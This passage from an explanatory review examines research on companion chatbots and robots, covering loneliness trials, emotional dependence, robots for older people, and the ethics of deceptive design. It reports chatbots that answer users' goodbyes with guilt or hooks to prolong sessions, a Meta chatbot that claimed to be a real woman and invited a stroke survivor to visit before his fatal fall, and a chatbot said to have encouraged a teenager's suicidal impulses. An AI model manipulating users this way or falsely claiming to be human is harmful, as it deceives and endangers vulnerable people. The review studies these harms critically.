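| Social health after the month | Lasting benefit | +0.04 (not reliable) |

The emotional health measure combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, while the social health measure combined loneliness and social connection. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial would have detected even a modest gain or loss.

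People also grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions over time, while liking them slightly less. In the first session, people found these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and grown used to the others. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Excitement also fades in a good friendship, but people usually come to feel better understood.

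Developers often collect ratings after a single exchange, when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its greatest advantage. A company that compared the versions this way would overestimate how much people will like the warm one a month later, and would miss the attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate setting at which both liking and attachment peaked. The strongest setting put people off, so a company optimising for acceptance has a reason to avoid it, but no reason to go below the moderate setting.

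People readily noticed whether the model remembered them, but this made no difference to how much they liked it or to their emotional or social health. Even people whose model remembered nothing felt that the relationship-seeking versions were more personal. In this trial, warmth produced most of the effects that companies often credit to memory, although a chatbot has much less to remember after four weeks than after a year.

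Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds. About 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and 41% liked it less. If those two trends were unrelated, the share with both would be:

0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28

The observed 23% is lower than that, so a good part of it may be ordinary variation in people's answers. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The share of people in this category was about 4 percentage points higher among those given a relationship-seeking version than among those given a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. When people also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the difference was about 9 points, or one in 11. Being in this category suggests a tendency and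 falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction.

Discussing personal matters didn't improve people's emotional health either. Those who did so ended the month slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with them, people who discussed politics daily were better off and people who discussed personal matters were about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have used better, rather than harming them directly. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

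The trial leaves out the people who cause the most concern. Its participants had agreed to talk to the model for ten minutes on a weekday as part of a study, while some people spend hours on companion apps. Sadness when a conversation ends is also a fairly mild sign of attachment, and doesn't show that anyone neglected a friend.

### Do lonely people seek out chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

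Longer studies have had to observe people's own choices about using chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Repeated surveys can show whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in loneliness.

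The results gave some support to both directions, but on different measures. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Neither measure showed a full vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

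In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that isolation leads to chatbot use, and more surprising that chatbot use leads to isolation. The second claim is also harder to establish, because chatbot use can come before isolation without causing it. For example, someone who loses a job between two surveys may turn to a chatbot within days and notice months later that her old colleagues have stopped calling.

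In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite character in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who also donated their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A company that asked users why they used the app would therefore underestimate how many had formed some kind of relationship.

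People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But at the same intensity of use, those who used them mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on the wellbeing scale than other users. Having a circle of close friends and relatives one standard deviation smaller was associated with about the same difference. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or were more willing to confide in them.

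Confiding usually does people good, so the last result is surprising. One explanation is that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond poorly to what people tell it. Another is that people who are already unhappy have more distressing things to confide. The donated chats fit the second explanation at least as well. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and these people may have been struggling long before they used the app.

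The findings on intensity and confiding are also fragile. They appeared only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main purpose, a group of about 130 people, and not when they used people's descriptions of their relationships. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's wellbeing fell. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, goes further than the paper's results.

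### What users say they gain

Many users are grateful for these products. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly one in five app-store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. One user of another app, Chai, wrote that it kept them company "all the time". Some of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study also reported emotional support, better moods and less loneliness. Others described excessive use, withdrawal from other people, or expectations that real relationships could not meet.

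App reviews are a poor guide to the average effect of companion chatbots, because people who found one useless have usually deleted it, and someone becoming dependent may be its most enthusiastic reviewer. But dismissing the praise would be just as wrong, because the experiments with Jessie confirm that the relief is real. Half an hour of relief has value for a person who is awake and frightened at night, even if she is just as lonely a month later.

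Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" (Stanford University, 2026), which explains how the benefits and harms could both be real. In this comparison, a chatbot relieves loneliness for a while, and whether it is bad for someone depends on what other company they have. The trials give some support to the idea that chatbots provide little lasting benefit. They give less support to the idea that chatbots reduce people's desire for human company, because few of them measured that over a long period.

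### What happens when users say goodbye

Pressure to stay on an app is harder to defend than warmth and availability, which have uses apart from keeping people there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when the user tries to leave. Between 12% and 23% of conversations from three chatbots included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. These farewells let a company detect when it is about to lose a user's attention.

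The researchers tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the character and then said goodbye. Across the five commercial companion apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some offered a reason to stay, and some ignored the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for wellness, produced no such replies.

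The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion responded with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

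| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
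| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite reply did. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14 times. The averages in the table show nearly 16 times as many messages, but only six times as much time.

People stayed because the chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say made them curious, and its more aggressive replies made some of them angry enough to argue. They did not stay for enjoyment, but a usage log would count all of their replies as engagement. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

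People said they would be much more likely to abandon an app that seemed needy or controlling, and to warn others about it. But hinting that there was one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest, caused no significant loss of goodwill. A company that tracked both usage and complaints would learn to drop the needy and controlling replies and keep the hints. However, people were stating their intentions after reading one exchange with an invented product, and they might feel differently after many such hints.

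It is less clear that companies produce these replies on purpose. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer huge numbers of characters, many created by users, and a character written as a possessive vampire may object to a goodbye because such characters do so in fiction. The business model doesn't predict the rates very well either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which rewards longer sessions, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The audit shows that the behaviour is common, but showing that companies keep it because it prolongs sessions would require internal test results.

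The harm to most people is also slight, since they spend only another minute and a half with the chatbot, and human friends often say "before you go" too. The extra time would matter more to someone who is trying to cut down and gives in every night. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was equally strong after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not need a long relationship. Nobody has tested it on people who already feel dependent.

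### Are isolated people affected most?

Isolated people could suffer more because they use companion chatbots more, or because the same amount of use does them more harm. The evidence for the first explanation is better. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in them. Non-binary users were also more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, perhaps because some of them had less support elsewhere.

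The same study found no evidence for the second possibility. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether people had many close ties or few, and further tests indicated that any difference was too small to matter. This also counts against the view that companion chatbots make up for missing friends. If they did, the isolated users who turned to them for company should have been doing relatively well.

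The trials can't settle the question because, like the experiments on flattery, they recruited from the general population and probably included too few severely lonely people. Older people may also respond differently, and most users of companion apps are young.

As with flattery, the same effect could have different consequences for different users. Someone who spends most evenings alone has fewer people to notice if a chatbot takes over her time, and less of a social life to return to if she stops using it. She may also have the most to gain, since the chatbot more often replaces time alone than time with friends.

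Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to find out how harmful attachments develop. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes two approaches, neither of which has yet shown who is most at risk. The team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and building simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users with different characteristics. The court documents contain unusually detailed histories, but only of cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue. Simulated users let the team test a chatbot without endangering anyone, but they can't show whether it damages a real person's friendships. The team hopes to identify when a conversation becomes unhealthy, early enough for someone to intervene.

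### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI is the best-known example of the risks to minors. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company for wrongful death. According to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), the boy died after his chatbot encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses. The company later limited users under 18 to two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and began to phase out their access.

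Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports the result of the auction that followed. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney, which had made the opening bid, won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims for $20 million. A court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

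The bankruptcy exposes a risk of attachment that has nothing to do with what a chatbot says. It is not evidence that the product harmed anyone, since companies fail for many reasons. UT Austin Computer Science warns that users have no control over whether a company discontinues a companion, and may mourn it as they would a person. Something similar happened at Replika, where users reacted with grief when the company removed erotic role play. Adult users of Character.AI should keep their characters and chat histories under the new owner, but the sale does not include the accounts of users under 18.

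## Older people's attachment to robots and chatbots

Most users of companion apps are young, and a student who becomes too fond of a chatbot usually has decades to find other company. A widow of 85 may have lost her husband, her closest friends and the ability to drive within a few years. She then has little company besides the robot or chatbot, and if her memory is failing, she may forget that it is a machine.

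Using AI for company is still uncommon among older people. In *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), a University of Michigan poll, 12% of people aged 50 and over had used it for social connection, although 55% had used AI they could speak or type to. Isolation also does not reliably predict who wants a companion. IT之家's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study in Singapore, cites estimates that 17% to 47% of Singaporeans aged 60 and over are socially isolated, but that only about 8% feel lonely.

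Other people often choose an older person's device. Care homes buy robot pets, welfare agencies hand out talking robots, and children set up their parents' phones. *不说姓名就安全？钱没丢就行？AI隐私安全老人“蒙查查”* (张, 2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, describes a 76-year-old woman whose daughter installed an AI app for her and granted it every permission. The woman worried about what it recorded but didn't know how to change the settings.

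Relatives may also take a device away. According to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2025), Shen Qi of Fudan University and her students began placing companion robots in nearly 50 older people's homes in 2021. Nearly 40% of the adult children removed the robot's phone card because they feared scam calls or leaks of private information, and 22% of families took the robot away to use it for something else. Older people who had grown fond of the robot may have had little say in whether they kept it.

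### Does Paro calm people with dementia?

The robot seal Paro has been tested in more trials than any other companion robot for older people. In the largest, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. In one group, each resident spent 15 minutes alone with a Paro three times a week for ten weeks. In another, residents had the same sessions with a Paro that was effectively a plush toy, with its robotic features switched off. The third group received only their usual care.

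In video recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. They also looked at and talked to the seal more than residents with the plush version did. But the working seal was no better than the plush one at improving mood or reducing agitation, and the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

Much of Paro's calming effect may therefore come from having something soft to hold. The features that make the seal seem alive held people's attention but didn't measurably improve their mood. Similarly, the relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial made people want more conversation without improving their health. But holding attention may matter more in a care home, where a resident who has sat in silence all morning is arguably better off talking to a seal, even if their measured mood doesn't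 improve.

Smaller trials have had more favourable results. In *Effects on Symptoms of Agitation and Depression in Persons With Dementia Participating in Robot-Assisted Activity* (2015), Jøranson, Pedersen and colleagues studied 60 residents of ten Norwegian nursing homes, half of which held group sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks. Three months after the sessions ended, residents of those homes had improved in agitation and depression compared with residents who had usual care. In *The Utilization of Robotic Pets in Dementia Care* (2017), Petersen, Houston and colleagues tested Paro with 61 people in American dementia units. Those who had Paro needed less psychoactive and pain medication than the comparison group.

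Neither trial used a plush toy for comparison, so the benefits may have come from the extra activity and attention. The medication result calls for particular caution because staff knew which residents had the seal and may have become less inclined to give them medication. If the result held up, it would still be valuable, since sedating drugs can cause falls and confusion in people with dementia.

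In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) list further reported benefits of Paro, including lower blood pressure, less strain on carers and better communication with care staff. They also note that researchers have chosen Paro so often that there is little evidence on cheaper robot pets. The trials are little help in judging dependence, because staff brought Paro for a short session and then took it away, so residents had little opportunity to overuse it.

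### Satisfaction with ElliQ and Hyodol

ElliQ, a table-top robot made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, suggests exercises and reminds its owner to take medicine. The New York State Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of older people, many of them living alone, and announced in 2023 that it had reduced loneliness by 95%.

The 95% figure is hard to take literally. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, the chatbot Jessie lowered loneliness by about a sixth after each conversation. The 95% is more likely to be the share of users who said they felt less lonely, which measures satisfaction. There was no comparison group, and people who had stopped using the robot were probably less likely to answer questions about it. The agency had also chosen and paid for ElliQ, so it had an interest in reporting good results.

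The agency also reported as a success that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week. Such a figure could reflect dependence as well as benefit. To tell the two apart, the agency would have needed to know, for example, whether users still went to their card games.

Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll that looks and sounds like a young grandchild. It chats, reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and has sensors that can alert a care worker if nobody moves. Local governments give it to older people who live alone. Favourable figures for such programmes often compare the same people before and after they received the device. This can easily mislead, because people tend to get a robot when they are at a low point, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway, as people without a chatbot did in the experiment with Jessie. A doll that reports to a care worker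 may also lead to more visits or calls, which the owner may appreciate more than the doll.

The grandchild design could make users feel responsible for the doll. Some Replika users feel obliged to look after their chatbot, and a doll in a child's clothes invites care much more directly. That feeling could give a lonely man a reason to get up in the morning, or make him reluctant to leave the doll alone in the flat. A satisfaction survey would not distinguish between these outcomes.

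### Eight sessions with a robot that acted happy and sad

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested directly whether older people become attached to a robot that shows emotions it doesn't have. They call this emotional deception, because the display may give users a false idea of what the robot is and can do. They recruited 17 people from two retirement villages and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90.

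Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which the humanoid robot Pepper taught them about the Seven Wonders of the World. In its emotive version, Pepper raised its voice and chin and spoke faster for happy subjects, and lowered both and spoke more slowly for sad ones. Ten people had four sessions with the emotive version and four with a neutral one, in varying order, while a control group of four had only the neutral version. An experimenter secretly triggered Pepper's replies because its speech recognition was unreliable.

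Participants answered questions from the Almere model and a second questionnaire about how they perceived the robot. They also rated nine statements about attachment, adapted from research on people's attachment to products. All answers were on a five-point scale.

The ten people who met both versions rated the emotive one no differently from the neutral one on acceptance, perception or attachment. They did see Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did (p = 0.046), but this is weak evidence. The two questionnaires on acceptance and perception covered 13 qualities, and if Pepper's behaviour had no effect on any of them, there would still be roughly an even chance of at least one result that strong:

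1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

(This assumes the 13 answers are independent, which is not quite true.) The ten also agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", one of several items the researchers tested individually.

Attachment did not grow over the four weeks. Most people had low or medium scores, but two had high scores from the first measurement onward. The table shows how attachment was related to trust and social presence.

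| Attachment to Pepper | People | Social presence (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| Medium | 7 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| High | 2 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

The most attached people were also the most trusting, so they might be the most likely to follow bad advice. But the last row includes just two people, so this is only a reason to investigate further.

In interviews after the last session, nine of the 14 said they would like to use the robot every day, and four said they would miss it. (The paper's discussion gives this second figure as 36%, which would be five people.) Two of those four had scored low on attachment, so they may have meant they would miss the visits and the novelty rather than the robot itself. Three people, including the two who were highly attached, called the robot deceptive but thought the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have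 been unpleasantly machinelike.

These results are mildly reassuring about healthy older people who take a few short lessons from a robot. Thirteen of the participants had a partner and said they were not lonely. The researchers excluded two recruits who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of memory and thinking, and who were closer to the people of most concern. Van Maris and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people with mild cognitive impairment scored higher on nearly all the same measures, but that study used a different robot in different situations.

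### Is it wrong to give someone a robot that seems to care?

Robert and Linda Sparrow objected to companion robots in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), long before the robots could hold a conversation. They argue that a lonely person who is comforted by such a robot falsely believes that it cares for her. It cannot, because it has no experience of illness, loss or death and so cannot respond to hers. Whoever gave her the robot has encouraged the false belief, so on their view she has been wronged even if she is happier. In an earlier essay, Robert Sparrow described enjoying a robot pet because of such a belief as "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort".

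Noel and Amanda Sharkey share the worry about deception but see more potential benefits. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they accept that robots could reduce human contact, but suggest that robots could also ease isolation and give people something to talk about. Amanda Sharkey adds that relatives may find it humiliating to see a confused parent petting a machine, even if the parent enjoys it. Bradwell and colleagues point out that human care is sometimes poor or abusive, and that a robot doesn't get tired or lose its temper.

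The main question is whether the comfort depends on a false belief. Several of the retirement villagers clearly had no such belief. One said of Pepper, "I take it for what it is: a distraction for when you are lonely". The Australian trial also counts against the Sparrows, because a plush toy that imitated no feelings did as much for residents' mood as the working seal. Other people seem to be in between. Bradwell and colleagues cite a study in which some people treated Paro as a live pet with a mind of its own while knowing it was a robot, as a reader may grieve for a character in a novel.

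Someone with dementia may be unable to keep that distinction in mind. If she believes the seal is alive, the Sparrows' description fits her much better, but it is less clear what her carers should do. A nurse who corrected her every afternoon would upset her and achieve little, since she would have forgotten by the next day. Taking the seal away would protect her from a false belief but deprive her of something she enjoys. The objection is stronger when the false belief affects what she does, for example if she gives up her lunch to feed the seal or stays in because it might be lonely.

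### Do older people share the ethicists' worries?

A common reply to the Sparrows is that the people concerned don't mind. Bradwell and colleagues are sometimes cited in support, and they found a gap between ethicists' concerns and those of the public. But they surveyed visitors to an exhibition on intimacy and technology, not older people. The 67 respondents had an average age of 28 and had just handled Paro and three cheaper robot animals. Most had older relatives, and 11 had a relative with dementia.

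In answer to an open question, 40 of the 67 participants said they had no ethical concerns and 20 named at least one. The participants then rated a list of possible concerns from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern).

| Concern | People who named it unprompted | Average rating when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer people unable to afford one | 0 | 4.72 |
| Use for carers' convenience | 0 | 3.98 |
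| Treating older people like children | 1 | 3.45 |
| Deception | 4 | 3.44 |
| Less human contact | 7 | 3.06 |
| Injury | 2 | 2.38 |
| Loss of privacy | 1 | 2.17 |

The ranking of concerns depends heavily on how people are asked. Less human contact was the concern they most often raised unprompted, but it came fifth of seven when they rated a list. They rated affordability highest, though nobody had named it unprompted.

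The researchers found no significant difference in the views of visitors with and without older relatives, and took this as a sign that people's views would stay the same if they came to need such a robot for a relative. For ethical concerns, however, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the survey is poor evidence that having a relative with dementia makes no difference.

Its most useful finding is that 39 of the 67 people would have bought a robot pet for an older relative, and that cost put people off more than ethics did. A manufacturer trying to please these customers would make the pet cheaper but have little reason to make it less deceptive.

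The evidence on older people's own views is mixed. Bradwell and colleagues say that in their work in care homes, they saw few ethical objections from residents and more from families. But in Pino and colleagues' study in Paris, older people and informal carers themselves raised concerns about stigma, dignity, privacy and the replacement of human carers. An, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, reviewed 72 papers on chatbots, voice assistants and talking robots, and found that older people mostly showed low acceptance of them for health purposes, partly because they feared losing their independence.

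Users' approval is also a weak defence against a charge of deception, because someone who has been successfully deceived won't complain. The retirement villagers who called Pepper deceptive and still approved of it are better evidence than those who noticed no deception, but there were only three of them.

In the Singapore study, 140 people aged 60 to 89, all living independently, talked to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot that appears as a friendly cartoon Singaporean woman. Measures such as ease of use and health explained 26% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Three social measures explained another 27%: how human it seemed, how sincere and natural it seemed, and how much the exchange resembled a chat with a friend. People were more willing to use it if it seemed sincere and friendly. After the researchers allowed for the closeness of the exchange, people who found it more human-like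 were less willing to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, suggests that people may want a chatbot to communicate well without pretending to be a person.

Designers could therefore make a chatbot's artificial nature obvious without losing older users, which would remove one kind of deception. But the study also gives them a reason to make the chatbot seem sincere, and a chatbot that seems sincere when it says it missed its user is the clearest example of what the Sparrows object to. The result on human-likeness is less certain than the one on sincerity, because it appeared only after adjustment for a closely related measure.

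### The survey of older people in China

Southern Metropolis Daily and a research laboratory investigated how older Chinese people use AI, and the newspaper published the results in June 2026. The main article on attachment, *与AI搭伙过日子，请AI来家吃饭！老人情感寄托风险* (张, 2026), reports that people who are very old, live alone or have a small social circle are more likely to rely on AI emotionally.

In a 2025 report by Alibaba and Zhejiang Open University, quoted in the article, the share of people who used AI fell from 60% at ages 61 to 65 to 43% at 76 and over. But in the newspaper's own survey, users aged 75 and over were more likely than those aged 60 to 74 to talk to AI for more than an hour at a time. Older people with less education who lived alone also talked to it more often.

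In the interviews, a 68-year-old woman who slipped in the rain said she opened an AI app before calling her son because she hadn't wanted to trouble him. The app's reply comforted her and advised a hospital check-up. A 75-year-old woman asked which son would have so much patience. In a video on social media, another woman told her chatbot that it was better than her children and invited it to dinner. A teacher in Wuhan said that some of his older students ask AI about their symptoms, choose the illness that seems most likely and go to a pharmacy without seeing a doctor.

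The article draws stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. It warns that long-term use makes older people stop thinking for themselves and grow distant from their families, but the newspaper did not follow anyone over time. The article gives no percentages from the survey. Another article in the series reports a sample of more than 200 people and about 20 interviews. If, say, 40 of them were 75 or over and half of those used AI, the finding about hour-long conversations would be based on 20 people. The newspaper had help from an open university for older people, a helpline charity and community centres. If these organisations recruited the respondents, the sample would overrepresent people who take classes or seek support.

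Even if the pattern is real, loneliness may explain the long conversations. Without her phone, the woman who fell might have told nobody, in which case the app did her some good. Chi Yukai, a psychologist interviewed by the newspaper, warns that constant agreement from AI may make older people stubborn and dissatisfied with their children. But in the closing article of the series, *直面“老有所AI”难点痛点，依托终身学习体系走出广东解法* (张, 2026), he also says that talking to AI can relieve loneliness for some who live alone, and that mastering it gives older people a sense of control.

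### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In the best-documented case of serious harm to an older person, a man acted on the false belief that a chatbot was a real woman. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke years earlier, and his memory and judgment had declined. In August 2025, Reuters reported that he had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character made by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was real, gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit.

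His wife tried to keep him at home, but in March 2025 he set off to catch a train. He fell in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The man probably would not have been hurrying to a station that night if the chatbot had not invited him, though the fall was an accident and someone in his condition might have fallen on another errand. The invitation is recorded in messages his family gave to Reuters. Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules, obtained by Reuters, did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting a meeting. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Their account is some evidence of a commercial motive, but it doesn't establish why this chatbot behaved as it did.

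Wongbandue's wife was in the house and objected to the trip, so company alone did not protect him. Messenger carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but a notice helps only readers who can understand it, remember it and believe it over a chatbot's repeated claims to be a real woman. An adult with sound judgment might have enjoyed the same messages as a game.

### Has anyone measured dependence or withdrawn care?

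Three fears recur in writing about older people and companion machines: that users will become dependent, that they will see fewer people, and that carers will use the machine as an excuse to do less. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications on robots in the care of older people, found all three. In one of those publications, the nursing scholar Hartmut Remmers suggests that carers may withdraw once a technical alternative exists, and lose the judgment that comes from working closely with people.

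The review collects arguments from 248 publications without weighing them, so the number of publications does not show how much evidence there is that these harms occur. It also lists hopes that robots will help people stay independent and bring them into contact with others. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the publications, because there is no accepted way to do this for ethical arguments.

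Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Assistive Devices in Healthcare*, searched for observations of actual users and found 21 studies, none with a comparison group. Each study had between 3 and 51 participants, for a total of 399. Nearly all the studies involved people with physical or cognitive impairments, so their participants are more like the people at risk than those in most chatbot research. Users were mostly positive, often felt that the device was a social presence, and reacted badly mainly when it malfunctioned or disappointed them.

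The clearest warning in these studies was about people changing their own behaviour to suit the devices, rather than about affection. They did this because the devices could do so little and were so hard to understand. For example, a man might learn to speak to his robot in short, fixed phrases, although the robot was supposed to adapt to him. The studies date from 2005 to 2020, so better speech recognition and language models should have reduced this problem since then.

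None of the 21 studies had a comparison group, so they could not show whether a robot reduced human contact. Only five took place in people's homes or had people live with the device. The Paro trials had comparison groups, but they measured residents' symptoms, and the researchers scheduled the sessions. They cannot show how an understaffed home would use a robotic seal that keeps residents quiet. In An and colleagues' review, older people's concerns included dependence, and talking systems had mixed effects on their health.

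Studies have measured attachment in small numbers of older people and found mostly modest levels. In this age group, dependence, lost human contact and withdrawn care are still mainly feared rather than observed, although the professional carers who discussed Marie's robot had seen clients stop doing tasks when a person was there to do them. Withdrawn care should be the easiest of these to test, because a care home could record how many minutes staff spend with each resident before and after a robot arrives.

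Dependence is harder to study because so many older people turn these systems down. Most of those who receive a robot or an app may never use it enough to depend on it, so the average effect across all of them would look harmless. Many of the people who keep talking to it for hours probably have nobody else to talk to, and they are also the least likely to have a relative who could tell a researcher what has changed.

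## Designing systems to refuse, disagree and involve other people

To prevent these harms, designers have to accept some friction, meaning a deliberate pause, question, disagreement or refusal that makes harmful behaviour harder. The focus groups on care robots favoured agreeing rules in advance and having an alarm that users could delay but not switch off. Ethicists have developed more general procedures for deciding how a robot should behave. Chatbot developers have tried to make their models flatter users less and direct people in crisis to someone who can help.

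### Collecting values before building a robot

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed, is a procedure for taking people's values into account throughout a technology's design. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they identify everyone the product will affect, including people who will never use it, and analyse the values at stake. In the empirical investigation, they interview or survey these people and test prototypes. In the technical investigation, they examine what the available technology can do and which values it supports.

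Marie, for example, sends her robot to the kitchen for a drink, although walking would help her leg ulcers. Designers following this procedure would consult her nurse as well as Marie. They might learn that Marie wants to stay in control and that the nurse wants her to move. They might then build a robot that offers to carry the drink while Marie walks beside it.

The result depends on which values designers look for and whom they ask. Friedman and colleagues proposed a list of thirteen values, including human welfare, privacy and autonomy, according to *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* points out that a fixed list may miss values that matter in a particular setting. Other designers draw the values from the people they consult, so the values depend on who those people are.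 In *Who Owns The Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. Their 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women at a computer science conference, and humanities academics. The participants worried that users might become attached to a robot that could not return their affection. But they were not chosen for needing such a coach, and people who do need one might have different priorities.

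There is a deeper problem. If designers simply build what people say they value, the procedure becomes another way of optimising for acceptance. van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, responds to the criticism that value-sensitive design has no ethical basis for choosing between values. Her care-centred version takes four values from the work of the care ethicist Joan Tronto: attentiveness (noticing a need), responsibility (taking it on), competence (meeting it well) and reciprocity (carer and patient responding to each other). It has six steps:

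1. Observe how people give care before the robot arrives.
2. Record how far this care expresses the four values, and who is responsible for what.
3. Describe the robot's abilities and appearance.
4. Describe the same care with the robot involved, from observation if possible.
5. Compare the two descriptions.
6. Recommend changes to the robot, to how people use it, or to policy.

In Marie's case, the second step would record that fetching drinks gives her exercise. The comparison would then show that the robot takes this exercise away, even if she is delighted with the robot, whereas an acceptance questionnaire would not detect the loss.

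Van Wynsberghe counts an activity as care only if it responds to a need, which is something a person cannot survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so she excludes bartending robots. This distinction gives designers a reason to treat an alcoholic's order for beer differently from an order for water, although a heavy drinker at risk of seizures may temporarily need alcohol. She also requires the person receiving care to take part intentionally, which she accepts that infants and people in comas cannot do. People with very advanced dementia may also be unable to do so, which means her method gives the least guidance about some of the people who most need protection.

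It is unknown whether the method prevents harm. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, no empirical study had followed it in full. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis from a project that ended in January 2026, Landuyt still describes the method as a theoretical model without the practical tools designers need.

### How robots affected care in 18 studies

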